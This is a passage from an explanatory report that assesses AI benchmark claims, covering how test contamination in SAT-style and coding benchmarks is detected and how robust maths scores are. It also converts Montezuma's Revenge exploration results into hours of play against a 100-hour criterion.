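p = (number of shuffles more probable than the published order + 1) ÷ (m + 1).

If the published order scores above all of 99 shuffles, p = (0 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.01. A model that had never seen the file would give a result this extreme only 1% of the time. If four of the shuffles scored higher, p would be 0.05. With 99 shuffles, p can't fall below 0.01, however well the model has memorised the file. A lower p requires more shuffles, so Oren and colleagues developed a faster version. It divides the file into blocks, compares the score of each block's published order with the average score of its shuffles, and combines the differences in a standard statistical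 test.

To measure the test's sensitivity, the researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text to which they had added ten test sets. The block version gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁰ for every set included at least ten times. It missed all three sets included once, and in a further experiment it became reliable at around four copies. When they applied it to four existing open models, they found little evidence of leakage. Mistral 7B had a p-value of 0.001 on a set of science questions, which they considered borderline because they had run so many tests. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the same test to multilingual benchmarks and reports p-values below 0.001 for several of these benchmarks on versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma.

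The guarantee against false alarms doesn't carry over to the SAT, because its questions are numbered and run roughly from easy to hard. A model might assign that order a higher probability without having seen the exam. A 58-question section is also far shorter than the test sets of 500 to 1,500 questions on which Oren and colleagues tried the method. The method would miss any exam that websites had split into separate questions. It also needs token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide, although the paper's title refers to black-box models.

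### When only the answers are visible

The simplest check that needs only a model's output is to give the model the beginning of a question and see whether it produces the rest. An auditor might type "A gym charges a one-time fee of $40 and". If the model continued word for word through the $25 charge to Maria's total of $240, the match would be hard to explain except by memorization, since another writer could have chosen different amounts. Merely mentioning a monthly charge would not be evidence of memorization, because that is the obvious way to continue the sentence.

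A model's failure to complete a test question is only weak evidence that the question wasn't in its training data. Yang and colleagues note that a model trained on a paraphrase won't reproduce the original. Developers' later training also makes models less likely to recite text. Yang and colleagues don't regard a successful completion as definitive evidence of a leak either.

In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) get more information from a model's answers by asking for one token at a time. At selected points in a document, they give the model the text so far and record whether it predicts the next token correctly. They then repeat the request with extracts from three similar documents added before the text. The extracts tend to improve the model's predictions if the document is new to it and worsen them if it has memorised the document. Checking 16 points in each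 of 100 documents takes 3,200 requests, which is affordable on a commercial service.

On 11 open models with known training data, this method separated seen collections of text from unseen ones with an average AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.73 for completing passages and 0.60 for Min-K%. The unseen collections were all newer than the models' training data, so the result could partly reflect differences in date, as Shi and colleagues' result did. Lau and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that differences in date or topic would not easily explain why helpful extracts make predictions worse. In a related experiment on individual documents, the AUC was only about 0.74. They also tested the method on commercial models but describe those results as mainly exploratory.

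### Marker strings

Test creators can prepare for leakage by adding a marker, often called a canary string, which is a random sequence of characters that would not occur anywhere else. BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, has one in each task, according to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024). Before training, a developer can delete any page that contains the marker. If a model later produces the marker, it almost certainly trained on a page that included it.

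The procedure for *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by AI agents, shows how an organiser might check for this. The marker is 28 characters long. A program first looks for an exact copy in the model's output, ignoring capitals and extra spaces. It then looks for near copies, using

similarity = 1 − (characters to insert, delete or replace) ÷ (length of the longer string).

If a model reproduces the marker with one wrong character, the similarity is 27/28, or 96%. The same marker appears in the public files and in the unpublished part of the test, so a model that reproduces it may have trained only on the public files. The marker can therefore reveal a leak of the unpublished part only if the developer had no access to the public files.

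A marker protects a test only while people leave it in place. Someone who posts a single question on a forum will probably not copy the marker, and a developer who wanted to train on the test could delete it. It is too late to mark the SAT papers from 2015 to 2020, because copies without a marker are already online.

### Why outsiders can't confirm the ten-exam limit

An auditor can show that a model has seen a test with one convincing trace, such as a long passage recited word for word. Showing that the model trained on fewer than ten SAT exams would require ruling out nearly all the others, which none of these methods was designed to do. Oren and colleagues caution that a non-significant result is not direct evidence that a test set was absent from the training data. In their experiment, a model that had trained once on 1,000 test questions looked no different from a model that had never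 seen them.

An auditor who knows a detection method's error rates could in principle use its imperfect results to estimate how many collections a model trained on. In Lau and colleagues' comparison, Min-K% caught 13% of the seen collections with the threshold set to wrongly flag 5% of the unseen ones. At those rates, an auditor checking 32 SAT papers would expect about four flags if the model had trained on all of them and about two if it had trained on nine, a difference that chance could easily produce.

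The researchers' own method caught 89% at the same false-alarm rate, which would be enough to tell nine papers from 32, but not nine from 12. The 89% applies to whole collections of text and to open models for which they already knew the right answers. Nobody outside the company can measure that rate for a closed model. The estimate would also miss papers the auditor didn't have, questions that were paraphrased in the training data, and questions used only in reinforcement learning.

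## Whether exam scores hold up on new and altered questions

Outsiders can't count the SAT exams in a model's training data, but they can test the model on new or altered questions and see whether its score drops. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics. Researchers have written new questions in the style of older ones, changed the names and numbers in existing questions, and tested models on competitions soon after students took them.

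### Three sources of a high score

A model can score well because it has memorized the questions, because it has trained on the same kind of test, or because it has an ability that carries over to other work. In the gym question, Maria pays a $40 fee and $25 a month, for a total of $240, and the model has to find the number of months. It might have memorized the answer, eight. It might have trained on thousands of problems with a fee and a monthly charge, and learned to subtract the fee and then divide by the charge. Or it might be able to work out costs well enough to get the same answer from a ten-page contract and a bank statement.

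These explanations predict different results when the test changes:

| Source of the score | New exam, same format | Old exam, new wording or numbers | Different kind of problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of the questions | Drops | Drops, especially with new numbers | No help |
| Training on the test task | Holds | Mostly holds | Drops |
| Ability that carries over | Holds | Holds | Mostly holds |

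Rewording a question is the weaker of the two changes in the middle column, because a model that has memorised the original can still match the paraphrase to it and give the right answer. Changing the numbers makes the memorised answer wrong.

A little algebra shows how big a drop memory should cause. Suppose a model remembers a share m of the old questions and solves each of the others with probability s. It should score m + (1 − m)s on the old exam and s on a new one of equal difficulty, so the drop is

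m + (1 − m)s − s = m(1 − s).

A weak model that remembers half the questions on an exam and can solve 40% of new ones will score 30 points lower when all the questions are new. A strong model that also remembers half but can solve 95% of new ones will score only 2.5 points lower. A small drop is therefore good evidence that a model can do well without remembering the questions, but poor evidence that it doesn't remember any.

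### New questions matched to an old test

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, created GSM1k, a new counterpart to the GSM-8K set of grade-school word problems. Annotators working for the data company Scale AI looked at three GSM-8K problems at a time and wrote new ones of similar difficulty, without help from a language model. Other annotators solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem for which the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed this check and a final audit. The researchers then removed 170 to match the size of the answers in GSM-8K, which left 1,205.

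The comparison is valid only if the new test is no harder than the old one, and the researchers checked this in several ways. Annotators correctly picked out the one GSM1k problem in a group of five 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 problems from GSM1k and 4.1 from GSM-8K. Two language models with training data older than GSM-8K did about equally well on both tests.

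Many other models did worse on the new problems, by up to 8%. The pattern was clearest in Microsoft's Phi models and those of the French company Mistral, almost all of which dropped. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM-8K's text also tended to drop further, with a rank correlation of about 0.6, which suggests that they had partly memorised it. But even these models could solve new problems. Phi-2 dropped by 6% and still got more than half of GSM1k right. By the formula above, memorising only about 12% of the questions would account for that drop.

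The leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, showed little or no drop. Either their developers had filtered the training data more carefully, or the models could solve the problems without having memorised them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it seems unlikely that the company had cleaned the data for that model alone. The formula also supports this explanation, because a model that solves 95% of new problems would drop by only five points even if it had memorised all of GSM-8K.

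These results are from 2024, and a rerun today would be less reliable. The researchers committed to publishing GSM1k by June 2025, so newer models may have trained on it. Even in 2024, the experiment could not detect training on the test task. The annotators had imitated GSM-8K as closely as they could, so a model trained on problems of that type would have done just as well on GSM1k.

### Changed names, numbers and clauses

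Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, altered existing questions instead. They turned 100 GSM-8K questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and set rules for filling the blanks, such as requiring a whole-number answer. They filled in each template 50 times to produce 5,000 questions. They also made versions with one or two extra clauses that complicate the calculation, and another with a clause that doesn't affect the answer. In the gym question, a complicating clause might lower the monthly charge after the first six months. An irrelevant clause might be that Maria stayed at home for two of the months, which doesn't affect how long she was a member.

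The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the 25 models tested. OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview were early "reasoning models", which write out a long series of steps before answering.

| Model | 100 original questions | New names and numbers | One extra clause | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0 | 88.3 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
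| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

In one question with an irrelevant clause, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. From results like this, Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models imitate the reasoning steps in their training data rather than reason logically.

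The paper's own figures don't support such a general conclusion. The paper reports that every model's performance drops when the names and numbers are changed, but o1-mini's score rose. The strongest models also did well on questions with two extra clauses, which is hard to explain if they were imitating memorised solutions. In five cases, the paper lists exactly the same score on the altered questions for a base model and its fine-tuned version. This looks like a copying error, and it makes some of the drops unreliable.

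The statistics are also open to challenge. Mirzadeh and colleagues compared each model's scores on 50 sets of altered questions with its single score on the originals, which they treated as exact. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts), Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected that both sets of questions are samples, so the test should account for sampling error in both. Gemma 2 27B's score of 92% on 100 original questions has a standard error of √(0.92 × 0.08 ÷ 100), or 2.7 points, so chance could easily produce its drop of 3.7 points. In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results would not be statistically significant under these assumptions, which they do not share.

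Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models with a method that accounts for differences in difficulty between templates. Only eight models had a significant drop. The altered questions also contained larger numbers than the originals, although the original paper said that the range did not increase significantly. Once Długosz and colleagues allowed for this, four of the eight drops were no longer significant. The large numbers also no longer mattered when a model wrote a short program and had a computer do the arithmetic. Only two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, behaved as if they were simply repeating learned patterns.

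A model that makes an error with a large number still loses a mark in an exam, but that's a different weakness from reciting a memorised solution. The retest weakens the 2024 conclusion, but it doesn't show how today's leading models would do, because all 20 models had fewer than 30 billion parameters and none was recent.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a LessWrong post, describes a rerun of the irrelevant-clause test on GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where most of the original researchers worked, had not released the original questions, so the experimenters had Claude Opus 4.6 write new clauses. With all 945 usable clauses included, scores fell about as much as in 2024. The experimenters then had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 check the clauses, and it judged only 117 to be truly irrelevant. On the questions with those clauses, scores fell by at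 most two points, a drop too small to distinguish from zero.

The post argues that the models had been making a reasonable guess, since someone who mentions five small kiwis may well want them left out. The weakness is that a language model chose which clauses to keep, and it may have rejected the ones that confuse language models. Claude Opus, as a second judge, kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, and the drop was still indistinguishable from zero, but Claude Opus is a language model too. A better check would be to give people the original questions and count how many subtract the kiwis.

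### Competitions scored soon after they are held

An altered question usually has the same solution method as the original, so a model that has learned the method can still solve it. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, avoid this by using problems from mathematics competitions that have just taken place. The organisers have checked the problems for originality, and the researchers test models within hours or days, before a developer could realistically train on them. Each model attempts every problem four times. The paper covers more than 50 models and 162 problems from seven competitions.

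Balunovic and colleagues also estimated leakage in older competitions. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) has new problems every year, so they compared each model's scores on the 2024 and 2025 papers, using human results to adjust for changes in difficulty. For example, if students at a given rank scored 60% one year and 50% the next, a model that scores 60% on the first paper should score about 50% on the second. Many models did 10% to 20% better on the 2024 AIME than predicted, and one, QwQ-Preview-32B, did about 40% better. The excess was much smaller on HMMT, a less famous tournament that is probably less common in training data.

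Leakage had therefore inflated the scores on a well-known exam, but the best models also did very well on the new one. GPT-5 scored 95.0% on the 2025 AIME and 88.3% on the 2025 HMMT, while students at the top 1% mark scored 84.4% and 66.8%. These scores are weaker evidence than the project's design suggests, because GPT-5 came out in August 2025, six months after both competitions. *MathArena* marks such results as a contamination risk. The Korean university entrance exam of November 2025 provides better evidence, because GPT-5 Codex was already available when students sat the exam. The model answered every question correctly.

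Even a new problem may resemble an existing one. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web for the 2025 problems and found similar versions of eight of the 30 AIME problems and one HMMT problem. Most were easy, so they made little difference to the results.

### Problems completed from a fragment

The gap between the 2024 and 2025 AIME also appears in a direct test of memory. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of a problem and counted how often they reproduced the rest exactly. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B:

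| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

MATH-500 consists of 500 problems from the widely copied MATH dataset. One of them begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Given only those words, another Qwen model completed the problem with the exact condition in the original, that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and correctly answered seven. Llama completed the same words with a different problem. Given only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% of them correctly. In the same test on LiveMathBench, which is newer than the model, it answered 2% correctly.

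Several groups had reported that reinforcement learning improved Qwen's mathematics even when the rewards were random. Wu and colleagues reproduced the effect on MATH-500, but not on a set of freshly generated arithmetic expressions, where only correct rewards led to steady improvement. They concluded that the random rewards had only prompted the model to retrieve answers it had memorized. They acknowledge that part of the gain on MATH-500 came from the model adapting to the prompt format. Long arithmetic also differs from competition mathematics, so the contrast between the two sets may have other causes, and the completed fragments are stronger evidence of memorization.

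### Correcting for practice on the test task

None of these experiments isolates the effect of training on the test task, since a model can practise for a new competition on problems from earlier years. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt name this problem in the title of their 2024 paper, *Training on the test task confounds evaluation and emergence*, which *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) cites. If one developer has added a million practice problems to its training data and another has added none, the difference between their models' scores partly reflects that practice.

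One way to correct for this is to give every model the same practice before comparing them. Suppose model A scores 60% and model B scores 70%, but B's developer had trained it heavily on similar problems. An examiner fine-tunes both on the same 10,000 practice problems and retests them. If A rises to 74% and B only to 72%, A was the better learner and the original ranking was misleading. Practice can change scores by at least that much, as it did for RoBERTa on WinoGrande.

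The correction works better for comparing models with each other than with students. Giving every model thousands of practice problems would make the SAT criterion's comparison with students less fair, whereas the ten-exam limit kept the models' practice closer to a student's. Fine-tuning also requires access to a model's parameters or to a service that adjusts them, which outsiders don't have for every commercial model.

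Mirzadeh and colleagues ran a small version of the most relevant experiment here, testing whether practice on one type of problem helps with another. They fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini on 10,000 questions with one extra clause. The model improved slightly on new questions of that type but got worse on questions with two extra clauses. We would expect this if training on a test task improved performance only on that task, even when another task is barely different. But this is a single result from a small model.

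### What frontier models remembered of a coding test

Large, recent models can also remember test questions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) described an audit of SWE-bench Verified, then the standard programming benchmark. The benchmark has 500 tasks from 12 public software projects. In each task, the model receives a bug report and the code from before the bug was fixed, and has to write a fix. A program then checks the fix with tests that the model can't see.

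To look for leakage, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task. GPT-5 was given the correct fix and had 15 turns to find a prompt that would make the model reproduce it, while another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answer. All three models could reproduce the fix or the exact text of some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a task and its fix from the task's ID alone. OpenAI published examples but didn't estimate how many tasks each model had memorized.

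The audit also found flawed tasks, which made the leakage problem worse. OpenAI's reviewers examined 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. That is 16% of the benchmark. Some tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. One required a function called `get_annotation`, a name not given in the task description, so a correct fix with a different name would fail. A model with no inside knowledge would struggle to score much above 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%.

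On a flawed task, s in the formula is close to zero, so remembering the answer adds almost a full mark. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which would add about six points to a score out of 100. In its written reasoning for one of them, it recalled that a parameter called `edit_only` had appeared in about version 4.1 of the software. The hidden tests require that parameter, but the task description doesn't mention the requirement explicitly. A programmer who follows the project might also know about the parameter, so the model's recall is partly ordinary professional knowledge and partly leakage.

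OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and asked other developers to do the same, and Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. On the suggested replacement, SWE-bench Pro, the same search found fewer and milder cases of leakage, and no model reproduced a complete fix from memory. Scores also rose quickly there. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that the success rate of leading models on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Memory probably doesn't explain all of that increase, but it could explain some of it because the tasks come from public code.

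An SAT question is much less vulnerable to leakage than a flawed coding task, because it contains everything needed to find the answer. A model that solves new competition problems gains very little by remembering old SAT papers. Leakage is therefore no longer a good reason to doubt an SAT mathematics score above 600 from the best current models, though it is still a good reason to doubt small differences between models and high scores on tests with badly written questions.

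### Whether an exam for people is valid for machines

A score can be free of leakage and still be weak evidence of any ability beyond taking the exam. Universities use SAT scores as a sign of other abilities, such as following a long argument or finishing a difficult assignment. Psychologists call a test valid if it supports the conclusions people draw from it, and validity depends on who is taking the test.

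A person's exam score helps predict their other skills because abilities tend to go together. Suppose exam scores and some other skill have a correlation of 0.7 among students. A student at the 75th percentile on the exam is 0.67 standard deviations above average, so the best estimate for her other skill is 0.7 × 0.67 = 0.47 standard deviations above average, or about the 68th percentile. But that correlation would come from data on students, and there is no reason to expect the same figure for a system that learned from trillions of words of text and may have practised on more exam problems than any student could read.

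Exams also deliberately leave out abilities that examiners can assume every student has, since testing them wouldn't help to rank students. Examiners don't check whether a candidate can remember what happened yesterday or notice that a page is missing. A machine might lack these abilities and still get full marks, which is roughly what Matuschak meant when he called GPT-4 amnesiac.

Mathematics competitions provide a small test of this. American students qualify for the national olympiad, where they have to write proofs, partly through the AIME, where they only have to give numerical answers. The system relies on students who are good at one being good at the other. Balunovic and colleagues tested several models on both kinds of problem, and on recent problems from Project Euler, a website whose puzzles usually require a computer program:

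| Model | Four answer-only competitions | Project Euler | Proofs, 2025 International Olympiad |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.3% | 55.0% | 38% |
| Grok 4 | 90.4% | 47.5% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% | 12.5% | 32% |

Lower scores are expected on the olympiad because it is much harder than the AIME, but the change in the models' ranking is more informative. xAI's Grok 4 scored far above Gemini 2.5 Pro when only the final answer counted, but well below it on proofs. Many of Grok 4's first attempts at a proof consisted of little more than a final answer. Training a model by rewarding only correct final answers might well produce this result, though xAI's training methods may not be the cause.

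There were only six olympiad problems, so the uncertainty is large. The graders also saw only the attempt at each proof that the model itself judged best out of 32, and one grader estimated that typical attempts would have scored below 10%. The results are from 2025, and models have become much better at mathematics since then, so the gap between answers and proofs may have narrowed or closed. The results still show that an inference that is safe enough for students could fail for the leading models of that year.

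### The reply from correlations across benchmarks

Anyone who wants to defend exam scores can answer that models' abilities go together too. Balunovic and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's ranks on two tests. It equals 1 if both tests put the models in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. The AIME, HMMT and a third competition, CMIMC, all had correlations above 0.8 with one another. A model that does well on one new competition can therefore be expected to do well on the next.

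But those three tests are very similar. The same calculation for Project Euler and the olympiad proofs covers only the four models that took both. From best to worst, the order is GPT-5, Grok 4, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro on Project Euler and GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini, Grok 4 on the proofs. Two models move by two places each, so Σd² = 8 and ρ = 1 − 48/60 = 0.2. Four models are far too few to establish a correlation, but high correlations between similar competitions don't guarantee high correlations between less similar tests.

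Even a perfect correlation among models would not justify comparing them with people. Suppose three models score 70%, 80% and 90% on an exam, and 7%, 8% and 9% on a practical task that most students can do. The two tests rank the models identically (ρ = 1), but the best model still fails the practical task 91% of the time, whereas a student who scored 90% on the exam would probably succeed.

Benchmark scores may also be correlated because developers have so far usually given newer models more computing power and broader training data, which improve many abilities together. This would produce high correlations even if the abilities were otherwise unrelated, and a developer could break the pattern by training a model intensively for one exam. The correlations are a fair reason to expect that a model with a higher score is better in general. But someone would have to test both the model and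 the students on other tasks to find out whether a model that matches the 75th percentile of students on the SAT also has those students' other abilities.

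## The Montezuma's Revenge criterion and its limit of 100 hours of play

The Atari criterion tests whether a system can learn a new skill through practice, which an exam doesn't show, and it limits that practice to less than 100 hours of play. That is a lot of time for a person, but the best-known learning agents needed between two and ninety times as much. In September 2026, a general-purpose language model got well into Montezuma's Revenge with help that those agents didn't have, including any information about the game in its training data.

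### Why the first key is hard to find

Parker Brothers published *Montezuma's Revenge* for the Atari 2600 console in 1984. The player guides an explorer through the chambers of an Aztec pyramid, collecting keys to open doors and avoiding skulls, snakes and long falls. The first level has 24 rooms, several of them behind locked doors.

The explorer starts on a platform near the top of the first room. To reach the key, he has to climb down a ladder, jump to a rope and then to a ledge, climb down a second ladder, jump over a rolling skull and climb a third ladder. *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which tests an agent in this room alone, lists the only rewards as 100 points for taking the key and 300 for opening a door with it. The game gives no points for getting halfway to the key, and one mistimed jump sends the explorer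 back to the start.

Early learning agents began by pressing buttons more or less at random. Suppose the route to the key has five hazards and random play gets past each one 5% of the time. The chance of getting past all five is 0.05⁵, or about one in 3.2 million. At ten seconds an attempt, 100 hours allows 36,000 attempts, so the agent would have about a 1% chance of reaching the key even once.

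An agent that never scores has nothing to learn from. DQN, the system with which DeepMind learned many Atari games from the screen in 2015, estimates the future points Q(s, a) that it can expect after taking action a in situation s. After each action, it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where r is the number of points just scored, s′ is the new situation, α sets the size of the correction and γ, slightly below 1, makes distant points count for less. If r is always zero and the estimates start near zero, the bracket stays near zero and the agent learns nothing about which actions are good. DQN scored nothing on *Montezuma's Revenge*, as Carlson (2026), in *TopoExplore*, recounts. An improved version, RainbowDQN, had reached only 544 points at the latest stage of training listed in *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), compared with 4,753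 for a human. That is roughly the value of one key and one door.

### What the clause requires

The system has to learn the game "based on just visual inputs and standard controls". It can use the picture on the screen, but not the console's memory, where a program could read the explorer's exact position. The standard controls are a joystick and one button, which allow 18 combinations. The system must also explore all 24 rooms.

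Researchers usually report play in frames, the still images that make up the moving picture. The console shows 60 a second, so the limit is

100 hours × 3,600 seconds × 60 frames = 21.6 million frames.

Most agents choose an action once every four frames and repeat it in between, so they make 5.4 million decisions in 100 hours of play. Papers often count these decisions as "steps", so a reader who mistakes steps for frames will underestimate the playing time by a factor of four.

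The words "equivalent of" in the time limit matter because agents rarely play in real time. They play on an emulator, a program that imitates the console and can run much faster, and researchers often run many copies of it at once. The limit applies to the total play across all copies, so a hundred copies running for one hour at normal speed use up the full 100 hours.

For more detail, the clause refers readers to a "closely-related question", presumably Metaculus' *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma's Revenge?* (2017). The median prediction of its 90 forecasters was June 2019 when it closed in August 2018. Two months later, OpenAI announced an agent that could explore most of the first level, though it had practiced for far more than 100 hours.

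### Rewarding an agent for new places

If the game gives too few points, researchers can add their own. In a 2016 paper, *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, Marc Bellemare and colleagues at DeepMind gave the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens. The bonus was roughly proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent had seen the screen. The agent therefore got about a tenth as much for a screen it had seen 100 times as for one it had seen once.

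Exact counts are useless here because almost every screen differs slightly from the ones before it. A skull may have moved by one pixel. The researchers therefore used a model that assigns each screen a probability, ρ, based on everything seen so far. After the agent sees the screen, the model updates and gives it a slightly higher probability, ρ′. If these probabilities behaved like ordinary frequencies, they would equal N/n and (N + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the total number of screens. Solving for N gives

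N = ρ(1 − ρ′) ÷ (ρ′ − ρ).

A screen seen once in 100 frames has ρ = 1/100 and ρ′ = 2/101, so the formula gives the correct count, N = 1. It gives a count above zero for a new screen that is similar to familiar ones, so the agent gets a smaller reward for seeing a skull in a new position than for seeing a new room.

After 50 million frames, or 231 hours of play, the agent with the bonus had found 15 of the 24 rooms, while an otherwise identical agent without it had found two. The agent with the bonus used only the screen and the normal controls, but it exceeded the 100-hour limit without finding every room.

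Random network distillation, which OpenAI introduced in 2018, estimates novelty in a different way. It passes each screen x through a neural network f whose parameters are random and never change. A second network, f̂, trains on the screens the agent has seen, learning to predict the first network's output. The bonus is the prediction error,

bonus(x) = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖².

The error is larger on new screens than on familiar ones, so the agent earns more for exploring. GamesBeat's *OpenAI made a system that's better at Montezuma's Revenge than humans* reports that the best version found 22 of the 24 rooms, and occasionally all of them. OpenAI's agent used only the screen and the normal controls, but its main runs took 1.97 billion frames, which is about 9,100 hours, or more than a year of continuous play.

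### Returning to promising places

Bonuses have a weakness that Carlson calls detachment. An agent may find two corridors, use up most of the bonus at the entrance to one, and then go down the other. Nothing then draws it back to the first corridor, even if most of the unexplored rooms lie beyond it.

Go-Explore, which researchers at Uber introduced in 2019 and developed further in a 2021 paper, avoids this by keeping an archive of the places it has reached and how it got there. It works in two phases. In the exploration phase, it repeats four steps:

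1. Pick a place from the archive, favouring those that it has seldom picked or seen, or that have unexplored neighbours.
2. Return to that place.
3. Explore from there for a fixed number of actions.
4. Add any new places to the archive, along with the best route found to each.

The second phase trains an agent to play the best route. The agent starts near the end of the route and practises until it can finish. The starting point then moves back a little at a time until the agent can play the whole route from the beginning. This works because the agent is never far from a situation it already knows how to handle.

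In the original method, the program carries out the second step by restoring the emulator state it saved at that place, which puts the explorer there instantly. Nobody can do that with a joystick, so it breaks the requirement for standard controls. The strongest versions also define a "place" using domain knowledge, such as which room the explorer is in and how many keys he has. Supplying those facts separately goes beyond "just visual inputs".

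Restoring saved states also makes the playing time look shorter. Suppose the program returns to a place one minute into the game and explores for 100 decisions, or 6.7 seconds. An agent that had to play its way back would use 66.7 seconds, ten times as much. The 2021 paper included a version that learns to walk back to the chosen place using only the game's controls, so every return adds to its playing time.

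Carlson ran Go-Explore again in 2026 with two shortcuts, saved states and domain knowledge. It reached the last room in 62% of runs, but even with these shortcuts it took a median of 42 million frames, or 194 hours of play, which is nearly twice the limit.

Carlson's own method, TopoExplore, adds a bonus for places bordering an unexplored area that is surrounded by places already in the archive. In five of six paired runs, it entered a surrounded room sooner than Go-Explore, by 186,000 to 853,000 frames, or about one to four hours of play. That saving could help an agent already close to the 100-hour limit. However, surrounded rooms are rare in Montezuma's Revenge, and the final scores did not improve.

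### The results in hours

The table converts the main results to hours of play. An hour is 216,000 frames.

| Method | Frames | Hours of play | Progress in the first level | Other clauses broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit in the criterion | under 21.6 million | under 100 | 24 rooms | – |
| Exploration bonus (2016) | 50 million | 231 | 15 rooms | None |
| Random network distillation (2018) | 1.97 billion | 9,120 | 22 rooms, occasionally 24 | None |
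| Go-Explore, as rerun by Carlson | 42 million (median) | 194 | Last room, in 62% of runs | Visual inputs, standard controls |

Some later agents trained on far more play. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 became the first to beat a human benchmark on all 57 games of a standard Atari set. Carlson puts its training at three orders of magnitude more than the 60 million frames in his own experiments. Exactly three orders of magnitude would be 60 billion frames, or about 32 years of continuous play.

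Other researchers have tried to improve sample efficiency, the amount of skill a learner gains from a given amount of experience. A common benchmark for this, Atari 100k, allows only 100,000 decisions, or a little under two hours of play. Its 26 games do not include *Montezuma's Revenge*, so progress in learning them quickly is only indirect evidence about that game.

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) provides the most relevant recent figure. An agent that earns a bonus for surprise can get stuck in front of anything random, such as a television showing static, because every image is new. The paper's method instead rewards an agent for getting better at predicting what it sees, which is impossible with static. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, it reached "non-trivial performance" within 20 million exploration steps, compared with 50 million for random network distillation. If each step lasts four frames,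 those figures equal 370 and 926 hours of play. If "steps" means frames, the newer method took 93 hours, just under the 100-hour limit. However, "non-trivial performance" is far short of exploring all 24 rooms.

Agents can learn faster when people give them a simpler description of the game. *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery* reduces the first room to five facts: whether the explorer is at one of three ladders or the right-hand door, and whether he has the key. *Mind-Studio* (2026) builds a small program that predicts how the game will respond to each action, so an agent can test moves before making them. It also works from a symbolic description rather than the raw picture. Both could reduce how much play an agent needs, but neither meets the requirement for visual inputs as written.

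Forecasters expected faster progress. In Metaculus' *What will the highest score of any ML model that is un-augmented* (2021), 35 forecasters gave a median prediction of 1.08 million points for the best score without domain knowledge by February 2023. The answer was 43,791, about the same as Go-Explore had achieved in the 2021 paper. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) sets a limit of 30 minutes, or 27,000 decisions, instead of 100 hours. In an undated copy, the median prediction of its 61 forecasters was 29 January 2026.

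### Language models at the controls

A reinforcement learning agent starts without any information about what a key does. A language model has learned from its training data that keys open doors and that skulls are probably dangerous, so it doesn't need random exploration to find a goal. For several years, though, this knowledge was not enough to play the game well. *Exploration with Foundation Models* tested GPT-4o on the game without any practice, and the model scored zero. It correctly identified that it should get the key but consistently failed to carry out the moves.

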